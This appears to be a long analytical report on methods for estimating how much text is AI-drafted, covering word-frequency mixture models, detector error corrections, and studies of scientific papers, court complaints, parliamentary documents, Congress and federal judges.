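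Let P(x) be the probability that a human-written sentence contains the same adjectives as sentence x, and Q(x) the probability that an AI-written one does. If a fraction α of all sentences are AI-written, the probability of finding a sentence like x is

(1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)

For a whole collection, the researchers multiply these probabilities together or, equivalently, add their logarithms:

L(α) = Σ ln[(1 − α)P(xᵢ) + αQ(xᵢ)]

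They choose the α that makes L(α) largest. This maximum-likelihood estimate is the share that would make the observed sentences most probable. A sentence with "meticulous" is much more likely under Q than under P, so it pulls the estimate up. A sentence without the word is slightly more likely under P and pulls the estimate down a little, but there are many more of these sentences. With only one word to count, the best α reproduces the word's observed frequency, so the method gives the same 30% as the formula above. Using many adjectives makes the estimate more precise.

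In reviews for ICLR 2024, a major AI conference, the word "meticulous" was 34.7 times as likely to appear in a sentence as in earlier reviews. "Intricate" was 11.2 times as likely to appear, and "commendable" 9.8 times.

Liang's team tested the method by mixing old human reviews with LLM-written ones in known proportions and estimating the LLM-written share. The error stayed below 2.4%. The method worked better with adjectives than with adverbs, verbs or nouns. Existing detectors did far worse. RADAR, Deepfake and DetectGPT each gave almost the same estimate whatever the true share was.

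On real reviews, the estimates were close to zero for conferences held before ChatGPT's release and rose sharply afterwards. They did not rise significantly for reviews at the *Nature* family of journals, so the method doesn't find AI in everything written after 2022. Liang also found that the use of ChatGPT only for proofreading could not explain the increase. The team later adapted the method to consumer complaints, job advertisements and press releases from companies and the United Nations.

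### A lower bound from excess vocabulary

The mixture method assumes that the researchers' AI text resembles the AI text that people actually submit. The assumption can fail because someone who asks for a plain, short paragraph gets different adjectives from someone who asks for an expert review. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem by not estimating m. They found 379 words whose use in biomedical abstracts had risen sharply since ChatGPT's release, including "delves", "potential" and "these".

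The excess use of a word that LLMs favor gives a minimum for the AI-written share. *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) gives the example of "these", which appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025, while the trend from 2018 to 2022 predicted 33%. LLMs must have helped write at least 17% of the abstracts, and probably many more, because some AI-assisted abstracts don't contain the word and some would have contained it anyway.

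A little algebra raises the floor. Nobody knows m, but no word can appear in more than 100% of documents, so

α ≥ (q − h) ÷ (1 − h)

For "these", this gives 17 ÷ 67, or 25%. The bound is exact only if every AI-assisted abstract contains the word, and many don't.

Holzwarth and colleagues improved the method by counting papers that contain at least one word from a long list. If the list is long enough, almost every AI-assisted paper will contain at least one of the words, so m comes close to 100% and the lower bound comes close to the true share. For example, suppose 20% of human-written papers would contain none of the words, but only 2.2% of current papers contain none. Human-written papers can then make up at most 2.2 ÷ 20, or 11%, of the total, so at least 89% are AI-assisted.

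The list can't be too long either, because if nearly every human paper contains one of the words, the calculation depends on a few exceptions and becomes unstable. The researchers therefore tried lists of different lengths, discarded those with a standard error above 2.5 percentage points and kept the one that gave the highest bound. Picking the highest of several noisy estimates could inflate the result, but in simulations with 100,000 documents a year, the estimate was always within two percentage points of the true share.

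The method was applied to almost 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers published between 2017 and 2025. The share of full papers with signs of LLM use was 19% in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025, reaching 89% in December 2025.

The 89% includes any paper in which an LLM edited any part enough to leave a trace, so some of those papers may have had only a light polish. When the researchers instead took a random 255-word passage from each paper, the estimate for the same month was 40%. The estimate reached 68% for passages from the Discussion section, where authors interpret their findings, and 32% for passages from the Methods section, where they list what they did in the laboratory.

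### Why estimates for scientific papers differ

The 89% estimate is far above most earlier ones, and estimates vary widely even for the same year. Andrew Gray, a librarian at University College London, used a simpler version of the excess-word method in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*. Gray took the fastest yearly growth in the use of certain words between 2016 and 2022 and assumed that it would have continued in 2023 and 2024. At that rate, about 849,000 papers in 2024 would have contained at least two of eight marker words, such as "pivotal" and "crucial". About 1,580,000 did, and the surplus was 12% of all papers published that year.

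| Estimate | Documents | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray, surplus of papers with two marker words | Full papers, all fields | 2024 | 12% |
| Gray, the same words | Titles and abstracts, all fields | 2024 | 1.4% |
| Kobak and colleagues, excess vocabulary | Biomedical abstracts | 2024 | 13.5% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts | 2024 | 31% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Full biomedical papers | 2024 | 52% |
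| Liang and colleagues, mixture method | Computer science abstracts | Early 2024 | 18% |
| Geng and Trotta, mixture method | Computer science abstracts | Early 2024 | 35% |

Much of the disagreement comes from treating lower bounds as estimates. The figures of 13.5% and 31% both describe biomedical abstracts from 2024, but the 13.5% is a lower bound, calculated as the gap between observed and expected frequency. It would still be correct if the true share were 31%. Gray's figure is also low because it uses the fastest growth on record as its baseline, which is a cautious choice.

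The estimate also depends on the length of the text. Gray's eight words gave an estimate of 12% for full papers and 1.4% for titles and abstracts, although the same authors wrote both. In a longer text, an LLM has more chances to use two of the words, and an author has more occasions to ask an LLM for help.

The two computer science estimates differ by a factor of two on the same abstracts. Holzwarth and colleagues attribute this to the different prompts and models each team used to produce its AI text, which give different values of m. Liang's team also counted sentences, which may explain part of the gap. Liang reports that the method is robust to changes of prompt, but that finding comes from one team's tests, and the factor of two suggests that the choice matters more than those tests indicated.

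The estimate also depends on which countries the authors come from. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 85% of biomedical papers from South Korea in 2025 showed signs of LLM use, compared with 82% from China and 28% from the United Kingdom. The average was 37% for papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 72% for all others. A database with a larger proportion of papers from those other countries will therefore show a higher share, even if no individual author behaves differently.

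Authors also react to the research. Several studies published lists of telltale words in March and April 2024, and Gray notes that some of the best-known words soon stopped spreading or declined, while less famous ones kept rising. A researcher who kept counting "delves" would have concluded that AI use had levelled off.

Surveys fit the higher estimates better. Holzwarth and colleagues cite one by the publisher Wiley in which over 70% of researchers said in mid-2025 that they used LLMs for help with writing. A survey measures use rather than text, and its respondents may not be typical, but it doesn't depend on vocabulary. Its agreement with the higher estimates makes it less likely that they result from errors shared by the word-counting methods.

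### Correcting a detector's count

Another option is to run a detector on every document and count the flags. The count is wrong in two ways, because the detector flags some human documents and misses some AI-assisted ones, but we can correct for both if we know how often each happens. A flag plays the same part in the equation as the word "crucial". It appears in human documents at the false positive rate and in AI-assisted documents at a rate equal to the sensitivity, so

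true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose a detector flags 12% of a ministry's memos and its false positive rate is 2%. If its sensitivity is 80%, the true share is 10 ÷ 78, or about 13%, slightly more than the flagged share. If its sensitivity is only 40%, the true share is 10 ÷ 38, or about 26%, more than twice the flagged share.

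The false positive rate matters more when AI text is rare. Suppose the detector flags 3% of memos and has a sensitivity of 80%. The true share is 1.3% if the false positive rate is 2%, but zero if that rate is 3%.

The formula fails altogether when a detector's sensitivity is close to its false positive rate, because the numerator and denominator both approach zero. This is roughly what happened with the three detectors that gave Liang's team the same estimate for every mixture. They flagged human and AI sentences about equally often, so their flags contained almost no information about the AI-written share.

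Sensitivity is harder to measure than the false positive rate. Anyone can measure false positives by running the detector on documents that predate AI drafting tools, but measuring sensitivity requires AI-assisted documents like those in the collection, and most of those don't disclose their AI use. The detector maker's own figure may be far off. In Pangram's tests, version 4 of its detector missed 0.34% of AI-written text. *SnapJudge* (2026) tested the same version on AI-written mathematical proofs extracted from PDF files, and the detector caught 32% of them. If Pangram flagged 20% of the proofs in a journal, the estimated AI-written share would be about 20% using the company's figure and about 62% using the figure for proofs. PDF extraction badly garbles mathematical notation, so the detector probably works better on court filings and policy papers, but most of those are PDFs too.

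Researchers also have to decide when a detector's result counts as a flag. Pangram 4 reports what fractions of a text are AI-written, AI-assisted and human. *IdeaLens* (2026) adds half of the AI-assisted fraction to the AI-written fraction and counts a text as AI if the total reaches 50%. *SnapJudge* counts every text that Pangram labels as AI or as mixed. *IdeaLens* would score a memo that is 30% AI-written and 30% AI-assisted at 45% and count it as human, while *SnapJudge* could well count it as AI. For detectors that come without a threshold, *IdeaLens* sets one that flags exactly 1% of 80,000 human documents. This fixes the false positive rate for similar text, but sensitivity can still vary.

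### State courts and *Detection Objection*

*Detection Objection*, a November 2026 study by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and its RegLab, shows how much these choices can matter for an institution's documents. The study examines complaints, the documents that open a civil lawsuit, from county courts. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, it covers 127,518 complaints filed from 2020 through 2026 in four courts in California and Oklahoma. Collection rules differed between courts, so comparisons between courts are less reliable than comparisons over time within one court.

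Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that legal writing is hard for detectors to classify because of its narrow vocabulary and standard passages, and that commercial detectors may not have been trained on legal documents. The researchers found that Pangram and EditLens either failed to detect AI in court filings or needed extensive tuning before they could.

To tune a detector, the team needed ground truth. They used filings by lawyers and litigants whom judges had reprimanded for citing cases that don't exist, because an LLM was almost certainly involved in those filings. The team took them from a public database of such incidents and combined them with a set of control documents into a benchmark called PhantomDocket. Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) puts the number of filings with fake citations at nearly 1,000.

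This improves on having an LLM write imitation filings. The documents in PhantomDocket come from real people who chose their own models and prompts and how much to edit. The researchers didn't have to guess at these choices, whereas Liang's team had to write its own prompts.

The second part of the study is a method called ScoreMix, which uses a detector's scores to estimate what share of a court's filings are more similar to the reprimanded filings, which contain invented citations, than to filings written before ChatGPT. It works much like the mixture method, but uses detector scores instead of adjectives and the reprimanded filings instead of synthetic text. Unusually high or low scores for legal prose don't invalidate the estimate, provided that the detector scores the two reference groups differently.

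In Santa Clara County, which includes much of Silicon Valley, Stanford HAI reports that hardly any complaints from 2022 looked AI-assisted, but over a third of those from 2026 did. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports a similar level in San Francisco and notes that the figures exclude debt collection cases. Among people who represented themselves in Santa Clara County, the share rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, according to Focal News. About a third of the complaints lawyers filed there also showed signs of AI.

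In the same study, one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same 2026 Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. If the true share is about a third, the setting that flags 10% catches at most 30% of the AI-assisted complaints, and the setting that flags 98% also flags about 97% of the human-written ones. Less careful researchers could have reported either figure as the share of lawsuits written by AI, and a journalist could not have told from the figure alone that it was wrong.

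Stanford HAI describes the calibrated estimates as conservative, which seems right for one important group, people who edit their AI drafts carefully. People whose filings contain invented cases didn't check their work, so their text is probably closer to raw LLM output than the text of a lawyer who rewrites each paragraph. A well-edited AI draft may look more like a complaint from 2021 than like the filings in PhantomDocket.

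The estimate could also be too high. An invented citation proves that someone used an LLM, but not that the LLM wrote the document. A lawyer could ask a chatbot for precedents and paste a fake one into a brief they wrote themselves. If PhantomDocket contains many such briefs, its AI examples are partly human prose, and ScoreMix could count some human-written complaints as AI-written. The near-zero result for 2022 limits how large this error can be. It's also unclear how well the benchmark matches complaints. They mostly set out facts and claims, while invented precedents presumably turn up more often in briefs that argue points of law.

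Two studies of federal courts lacked this kind of calibration. *The New Pro Se* (2026) scored complaints on three features that its researchers expected of AI text: sentences of similar length, a high density of AI-favoured words and a more varied vocabulary. They set the threshold using complaints from before AI tools were available, and found a net increase in flagged complaints of 9.8% after the tools arrived. Among complaints that did not use a standard form, the increase was 13.9%. Subtracting the earlier rate corrects for false positives, but the calculation doesn't account for AI-assisted complaints that the measure missed. The result is another lower bound because it uses the numerator of the correction formula without dividing by the denominator.

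The other study, *Pro Se Automation*, ran a detector on 1,600 federal complaints and flagged 18% of those from 2026. That looks much lower than Stanford's figure of over a third. The two shares needn't match, because the courts and litigants differ. But if the detector caught only half of the AI-written complaints, the true share would be 36%. Nobody has measured how many it misses on those complaints.

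### What a sound estimate requires

The most basic check is to run the whole procedure on documents from before 2022, when hardly anyone could have used an LLM to write them. An estimate well above zero for those years means something is wrong. According to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*, the detector flagged one of 800 complaints from before 2023 in the sample for *Pro Se Automation*. False positives therefore can't explain much of the later rise.

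Old documents are a fair control only if the detector receives them in the same form as the new ones. *SnapJudge* notes that software for reading scanned pages can insert symbols that LLMs often use, which makes human text look more like AI text. If a ministry's memos from 2019 are scans and those from 2026 are digital files, the false positive rate may differ between the two. Gray checked for a related problem, that the database of scientific papers might have started to include more full texts, by counting papers that contained "red", "blue" and "yellow", words that LLMs should not especially favor. The surplus of such papers in 2024 was only 0.6%.

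A control from before 2022 measures a detector's false positives, but measuring its sensitivity requires a separate test. A researcher studying ministerial memos could have current LLMs rewrite several hundred old ones, as Nakajima and Mizuno did with scientific abstracts. It would help to include light edits, heavy rewrites and memos that officials had revised afterwards, because sensitivity differs for each. The results go out of date quickly because detectors can miss much of a newly released model's text. Using last year's sensitivity could then make a real increase in AI use look like a decline.

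Using several detectors helps reveal mistakes in these error rates. The detectors' raw counts may differ a great deal, as Pangram's and GPTZero's did on newspaper articles, but the estimates should roughly agree once each count is corrected for that detector's errors. If they don't, at least one of the error rates is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence when the detectors were trained on similar text, because they may make the same mistakes. A word-frequency estimate is a better check because it relies on different assumptions.

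An estimate also has to state its unit, because the share of documents can be far higher than the share of words. Liang's team preferred to count sentences because they thought few reviewers would have ChatGPT write an entire review. Counting whole reviews tended to give a slight overestimate.

The hardest problem is that people may adopt AI's vocabulary in their own writing. An official who reads LLM memos all day may start to type "crucial" without any help, and Holzwarth and colleagues cite some evidence that people have begun to use such words in speech. This can't be detected from old documents, which predate the change. Other people deliberately avoid words that might make them look like chatbot users, which pushes the estimates down. Holzwarth and colleagues think both effects are smaller and slower than that of LLM editing, but say it is unclear which of the two is stronger. Their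 method also has to project the writing habits of 2018–2022 forward to the end of 2025.

In the earlier illustration, 20% of human-written papers and 2.2% of current papers contained none of the marker words, which gave an AI-written share of 89%. If human authors have since absorbed so much of the vocabulary that only 10% of the papers they write unaided would contain none, the share would be 1 − 2.2 ÷ 10, or 78%. An estimate based on a single word is more sensitive to such changes. If human use of "these" had risen from 33% to 42% of abstracts, about half of the 17-point excess would disappear.

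## How much of what legislatures publish is drafted with AI?

Legislatures are good places to measure AI drafting because they publish almost everything that members say or submit, and their archives go back long before ChatGPT. Recent counts find signs of AI in 2% to 27% of documents or speeches, depending on the chamber, the kind of text and the method. Most of this text has no legal force, and there is much less evidence about bills and statutes.

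### Statements in London and motions in Stockholm

Suvanto and colleagues built one detector for British parliamentary documents and another for Swedish ones. For each language, they used 1,400 texts from before ChatGPT and 1,400 LLM versions of them. Google's Gemini wrote all the Swedish versions and half of the British ones, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini wrote the rest.

Each detector is a linear classifier, which gives every common word and two-word phrase a weight and adds the weights up:

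s = b + Σ wᵢfᵢ

Here fᵢ is how often the i-th word or phrase appears, wᵢ is its weight and b is a constant. The detector classes a text as AI-written if s is zero or more. A word that appears 30 times in the AI texts and 10 times in the human ones starts with a weight of (30 − 10) ÷ (30 + 10), or 0.5. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce errors. On paragraphs kept out of the training, the English detector was right 95.0% of the time and the Swedish one 97.2%.

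Because the score is a simple sum, anyone can see which words produced it. "United Kingdom" counts towards AI and "UK" towards a human author, but no single word has much influence on the classification. One AI-written passage about Britain's work with its partners scored 13.6. Changing "United Kingdom" to "UK" lowered the score to 8.8, and replacing several more words with synonyms lowered it to 2.9, which still counts as AI. When the researchers asked Gemini to make the passage more human, the new version scored −0.3, just low enough to count as human, but it was much shorter.

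The researchers then ran the detectors on 4,209 British and 13,565 Swedish texts dating from 2021 to April 2026. They scored each text both as a whole and paragraph by paragraph, and flagged any text with at least one paragraph that the detector confidently classed as AI-written.

| UK year | UK, whole text | UK, any paragraph | Swedish session | Sweden, whole text | Sweden, any paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
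| 2021 | 0.13% | 2.35% | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 0.13% | 3.51% | 2021–22 | 0.03% | 0.99% |
| 2023 | 0.13% | 4.44% | 2022–23 | 0.11% | 1.66% |
| 2024 | 0.29% | 6.09% | 2023–24 | 1.85% | 4.06% |
| 2025 | 0.23% | 8.09% | 2024–25 | 4.73% | 7.99% |
| 2026 | 2.12% | 15.45% | 2025–26 | 6.47% | 9.43% |

Nobody was using ChatGPT in 2021, so the 2.35% of British texts flagged that year are false positives. If the detector's false positive rate hasn't changed, about 13% of the 2026 texts contain a paragraph flagged for another reason, presumably AI. The same calculation gives about 8% for Sweden. These are probably underestimates, because the detectors miss some AI paragraphs. But the British rate was already 3.5% in 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only the last month. The increase may be chance, or the language of the documents may have been changing for other reasons, in which case the 13% is slightly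 too high.

The AI-written share of words is much smaller than the share of documents. The British texts average about 12 paragraphs. If each text that really used AI had one AI paragraph, the AI-written share would be 13% by documents and about 1% by words. The whole-text results for Britain are consistent with this, as only 2.1% of the 2026 texts looked AI-written overall. That is probably five or six documents, since the 2026 data cover four months and the detector's single error in 2021 implies under 800 texts a year. In Sweden the two measures are closer, which suggests that Swedish authors more often had an LLM write the whole text. The researchers warn against comparing the countries directly, because the languages and the detectors differ.

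The Swedish and British texts are also different kinds of document. The Swedish texts are motions, proposals that members of parliament put forward for a vote. The British ones are written statements from Hansard, the official record of Parliament. Ministers use these to announce a policy or report on a meeting, and civil servants usually draft them. One of the study's examples, about a whaling conference, reports that "all UK objectives for this meeting were achieved". The study describes its source correctly but later calls the British texts "motions" too. Press releases from the researchers' universities, Edinburgh Napier University's *Calls for greater transparency* (2026) and Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* (2026), repeat the mistake. The headline of Euronews' *Politicians are letting AI write speeches and laws without telling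 voters* (2026) refers to speeches and laws, neither of which the study examined.

So the British figures mostly describe government departments, which had their own chatbots by then, and are weak evidence about backbench MPs. Both press releases report no significant difference between political parties, but the study doesn't compare parties. Written statements would be a poor basis for that comparison because nearly all ministers belong to the party in power.

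Some coverage also counts false positives as AI use. Edinburgh Napier University reports that 243 of about 4,200 British texts contained AI-assisted content. At the 2021 error rate, we would expect about 99 of those texts to be flagged even if nobody had used an LLM. Holyrood's *AI use is on the up by MPs* (2026) reports that use has quadrupled in four years, which fits the rise from 3.5% to 15%, but nearly all of the 3.5% is false positives.

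The Swedish figures exclude motions shorter than 2,000 characters, which make up more than half of those submitted since 2021. The rate of AI drafting among these short motions could be lower, because two or three paragraphs are easy to write by hand, or higher, because they are even easier to produce in bulk with a chatbot.

The growth may also have been less sudden than it looks in the table. The detectors were trained on text from LLMs that were current in 2026, so they may have missed some text generated with older versions of ChatGPT in 2023.

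### Speeches

Debates in the chamber provide better evidence about MPs. About one word in ten spoken in British parliamentary debates comes from text drafted with AI, according to Jutarnji list's *Ovo su političari kojima umjetna inteligencija piše govore* (2026), the Croatian version of an analysis by *The Economist*. Because this is a share of words, it is far higher than anything the written statements imply. The newspapers that accused MPs of using AI were probably right, although the study they cited was about other documents.

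Speeches in the Welsh parliament, the Senedd, show a similar rise. *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Lies* (Allen, 2026) compares 300 extracts from speeches made before ChatGPT's release with 300 later ones, each matched for length and type of business. Pangram flagged none of the early extracts and 43 of the later ones (14%) as wholly or partly AI-generated. The rate was 1% for 2024–25, 15% for early 2026 and 27% after the election that May. Those rates imply about 100 extracts per period, which gives the last one a margin of error of about nine points. The election also enlarged the Senedd from 60 members to 96, so part of the final increase may come from new members using AI more than returning ones. The flagged extracts came from all the major parties and included ministers' prepared replies.

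A speech written by an LLM can still express exactly what the member thinks, and politicians have long read out speeches written by other people. Occasionally it is obvious that the speaker hasn't read the text beforehand. An investigation in New Brunswick, Canada, found that members had apparently read drafting instructions aloud.

### Counting "I rise to speak"

Before researchers ran detectors on parliamentary speeches, journalists searched Hansard for phrases common in chatbot output. In PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Divided Over Whether They Should Use AI*, Labour MP Mike Reader said that he and his team play "ChatGPT Bingo" during debates, listening for openings such as "I rise to speak in support of". PoliticsHome found "I rise to speak" 601 times in roughly the first eight months of 2025, compared with 131 in the same months of 2024 and 227 in 2023.

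AI probably explains part of this large increase, but the count fell by 42% between 2023 and 2024, when ChatGPT was becoming more popular. The general election that summer is a better explanation for the low 2024 figure, because it closed Parliament for weeks and left fewer speeches to search. Dividing the count by the number of speeches would allow a fair comparison between years.

The election also replaced more than half of the MPs in the House of Commons, and a Hansard Society podcast suggested that some of the new members had simply picked the phrase up from colleagues. The phrase also predates chatbots, as it was first used in the Commons almost 200 years ago, according to Windows Central's *British politicians are apparently using ChatGPT to write their speeches*.

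Nobody measured how often "I rise to speak" appears in AI-written speeches, so counting the phrase can't show what share of speeches AI wrote. The true number of AI speeches would be far higher than the excess of a few hundred if LLMs open one speech in three with the phrase, and lower if MPs copied it from one another. Publicity also makes the phrase less useful as a marker, since a careful speechwriter can delete it. Speeches that mock the phrase add to the count too. The Independent's *Labour MPs accused of using ChatGPT to write speeches* reports that Tom Tugendhat, a Conservative MP, quoted it in the Commons when he accused Labour members of reading out ChatGPT's words, and a search of Hansard would include his speech.

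The number of written questions MPs and peers sent to ministers doubled between 2024 and 2025, and Commons clerks blamed AI, according to The Spectator Australia's *Parliament's artificial scrutiny* (2026). The shortened parliamentary year in 2024 and the new MPs could account for much of that rise. If the clerks are right, AI affects government even when the questions are unremarkable, because officials have to spend time answering them.

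### The US Congress

The Congressional Record, the published proceedings of the US Congress, contains both speeches and documents that nobody reads aloud. These documents include "extensions of remarks", which members submit and which are mostly congratulations, tributes and commentary. For *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Nicholas Decker ran the Record and the full text of every bill from the last two Congresses, the first of which began in January 2023, through Pangram, an AI-text detector. Pangram supplied much of the detection free of charge.

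About 3% of floor speeches and 26% of extensions of remarks were largely AI-written. Including speeches with some AI text almost doubles the figure for speeches, whereas extensions tend to be either all AI or all human. We might expect this from staff with limited time, since a text such as a tribute to a retiring fire chief follows a familiar pattern and will have few readers.

The detector company Originality.ai found a higher rate for speeches. Gillham (2026), in *Likely AI Language Surged Across the Congressional Record*, classed 8.4% of floor remarks from 2025 as likely AI, and 12.2% of those from the first seven and a half months of 2026. Decker's analysis covers a different period, which includes 2023, when few offices had adopted the tools. Gillham also left out remarks of 100 words or fewer, many of which are procedural, and used the company's own detector. Neither analysis corrects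 its count for the detector's errors on congressional speech, so it is hard to say how much of the gap would remain after such a correction.

AI use is concentrated in certain offices. Among the 270 members with at least ten remarks in Gillham's 2026 data, the detector flagged no remarks from 80 members and more than 40% of remarks from 25. The share of remarks flagged was 14.8% in the House and 6.6% in the Senate, and it was higher for Republicans than for Democrats in both chambers.

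Decker also had Claude rate the texts on five scales, including economic and social ideology, to see whether AI changes what politicians say. In both parties, AI-written text was more socially progressive than human-written text, even after he allowed for each member's ideology. The difference was about 30% of the gap between the parties. AI-written speeches also used "we" more often than "I" and referred less often to particular bills.

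The progressive slant has several possible causes. LLMs may make a text sound more progressive, or staff may use them more for texts that would sound progressive anyway, such as tributes to community groups. Decker suspects both. Microsoft's Copilot, which House offices could sign up for from January 2026, also refuses to criticise parties or politicians, so staff may have to write their harshest attacks without it. The rating method could also contribute if Claude mistakes the polite, inclusive wording of LLMs for a political position. One could test this by having an LLM rewrite speeches from 2019 without changing their arguments, then checking whether Claude's ratings change.

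The slant was smaller in bills and seemed to come from resolutions, many of which only express an opinion. Decker found no change in the ideology of substantive legislation. Members who used AI also did not introduce more bills, after he accounted for how many they had introduced before.

This is a first pass by one person, published as a blog post, and Decker has already withdrawn one of its results. Using quarterly payroll records, he first reported that staff who moved to a new office took their AI use with them. But AI use was rising almost everywhere, so an office would probably use more of it after hiring someone even if the new hire never used a chatbot. Decker had tried to remove that general trend but made a mistake. After the error was corrected, there was no evidence that staff took their AI use with them. The post's introduction still includes the withdrawn result.

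A bigger difficulty is that bills are only a small part of what Congress does. In a comment on the post, the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that works with Congress on technology, objected that counting bills misses oversight of government, the quality of legislation and casework (helping constituents with their problems). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) offers some evidence for this objection. It reports that one subcommittee had AI suggest witnesses for a hearing and help write the questions. The choice of witnesses can affect what Congress learns, but it would not show up in a count of bills. Mike Flood, a Republican congressman, consulted a chatbot about where private equity firms were buying houses while he worked on a housing bill that passed this year. Pangram would not detect that in the bill, even if the chatbot's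 answer affected it.

### Text that becomes law

In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed an ordinance that stops the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. After it took effect, Ramiro Rosário, the councillor who proposed it, revealed that ChatGPT had written the text and that he had submitted it without telling his colleagues. We know about this case because Rosário chose to publicise it. The AI-written share was high, but he already knew what he wanted the law to do, and the council might well have passed the same measure if he had written it himself.

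An LLM may have more influence by writing a small part of one law than by writing all of another. Arizona state representative Alexander Kolodin said he used ChatGPT to write part of the definition of a deepfake in a 2024 law. The definition determines which videos the law covers, so slightly different wording could change who wins a case.

Such cases are hard to find from the text alone. Statutes follow set forms, which leave little room for an LLM's usual style to show, and professional drafters often rewrite what politicians send them. In the US House, the Office of the Legislative Counsel does this work. *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* (Burke, 2025) describes the office's task as producing "clear, faithful, and coherent expressions of legislative policies". If a congressional aide asks a chatbot for a bill and the office's lawyers redraft it, the final text may keep all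 of the chatbot's exceptions and deadlines but none of its sentences. Gillham cites a *Politico* report that AI-shaped requests were causing problems inside the office. Those requests are confidential, so outsiders can't run a detector on them.

The House allows AI to help write legislation but not to finalise it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The House bought 6,000 Copilot licences in 2025, and staff now use about half of them. One Republican aide writes amendments to spending bills with Copilot. Many staff don't know the rules, and nobody interviewed could name a case in which the House or Senate had punished someone for breaking them.

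In summer 2026 the office of Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican congresswoman, filed an amendment to the annual defence bill with a summary that included a timestamp and the words "Claude responded:". Luna replied that most staff use AI. The summary has no legal force, and the pasted text in it doesn't show who wrote the amendment itself. Some state legislatures have no rules on AI use. Amber Hulse, a state senator in South Dakota with no full-time staff, uses AI to write legislation and speeches.

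Official programmes for drafting laws with AI are still much rarer than this informal use. *Legislatures and Legislation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2025) cites a 2024 survey by the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of national parliaments, to which 115 parliaments or chambers responded. Only 3% used AI to draft bills and manage amendments, but 27% planned to do so. About 29% used AI for some purpose, most often to transcribe debates. The survey predates much of the recent growth. Because it asked what institutions had adopted, it may also have missed members using personal ChatGPT accounts, the kind of private use that produced Rosário's ordinance.

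The United Arab Emirates has one of the most ambitious programmes. In April 2025 it announced an AI system to help write new laws and suggest changes to old ones, and predicted that this would speed up lawmaking by 70%. The forecast doesn't cover how much of the system's wording lawmakers would keep.

Other projects use AI to manage the text that legislatures receive. Bar-Siman-Tov describes experiments in which Italian researchers had ChatGPT and Gemini check amendments against formal rules and put them in order for voting. Opponents of one bill in the Italian Senate once submitted millions of amendments to delay it. LLMs could make that tactic easier, but could also help staff sort the amendments. The order of votes can decide which amendments survive, so the sorting may matter even if an LLM writes none of the bill.

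The Congressional Research Service, which provides the US Congress with nonpartisan analysis, tested AI on a backlog of bill summaries. Its director, Karen Donfried, told a House committee in June 2026 that less than 3% of the results met the service's standards, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026). The service asked for $1.6 million to hire specialists and obtain a confidential model built for the task. According to the Committee on House Administration, Donfried also advised members at the hearing to consult the service before turning to a chatbot, because she was not confident that AI models could produce accurate analysis.

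## How much of what courts read and write is drafted with AI?

Most of the American federal judges who answered a survey in December 2025 had used AI at work, but only two said they used it to draft orders, opinions or other documents filed in cases. AI text seems to be more common in what judges receive, such as the complaints that open lawsuits. Judges' own writing is harder to study than politicians' speeches, because a ruling carries the judge's name even if clerks, interns or the parties' lawyers wrote parts of it.

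### What judges report

In *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed 502 judges chosen at random from 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges. Of the 502, 112 replied. Linna believes this is the first study of federal judges' AI use with a random sample, according to Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026).

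Just over 60% of the judges who replied had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work, and 22.4% used one weekly or daily. The most popular was the AI research feature in Westlaw, a legal database, followed by ChatGPT.

| Use | Judges (of 110) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Legal research | 33 | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 17 | 15.5% |
| Drafting documents not filed in cases, such as letters | 8 | 7.3% |
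| Informing decisions | 5 | 4.5% |
| Editing documents filed in cases | 3 | 2.7% |
| Drafting documents filed in cases, such as opinions | 2 | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 2 | 1.8% |
| "I don't use AI in my work" | 56 | 50.9% |

Only two judges in the survey used AI to draft filed documents, so by chance alone the true share could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 6.4%, or between four federal judges and more than a hundred. The survey's figure for a broader category, "decision making", is 10.9%, but that includes judges who used AI only to prepare questions for a hearing.

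Some answers contradict each other. Fifteen judges who said they didn't use AI in their work had just reported using one of the listed tools, including three who used one weekly. Jaitley and colleagues suggest this could reflect an oversight or very light use. Some judges may also not consider a feature inside Westlaw to be AI. One respondent asked whether text prediction would count, and another used no AI tools but had a spouse who used them and shared the research.

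A bigger problem is that 390 of the 502 judges didn't reply. If none of them used AI, the share of users among all 502 would be 14%, and if all of them did, it would be 91%. Neither extreme is plausible, but we can't determine the true share from the survey. Judges who like AI may have been more likely to reply, and those who didn't want to discuss their use may have ignored the email. Uneven response between courts matters less. Bankruptcy judges had the highest response rate and used AI more regularly than magistrate or district judges, but weighting each type of court by its actual number of judges leaves the share using AI weekly or daily at about 22%. Only six appeals judges replied, too few to support any conclusion about them.

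Judges may also not know how much their staff use AI. They reported more use by clerks and others in their chambers than by themselves (40% versus 30% for legal research), and some wrote that they weren't sure. Jaitley and colleagues think judges are more likely to underestimate their staff's use than overestimate it. One judge in five formally prohibits AI in chambers, which gives staff who use it anyway a reason not to tell the judge.

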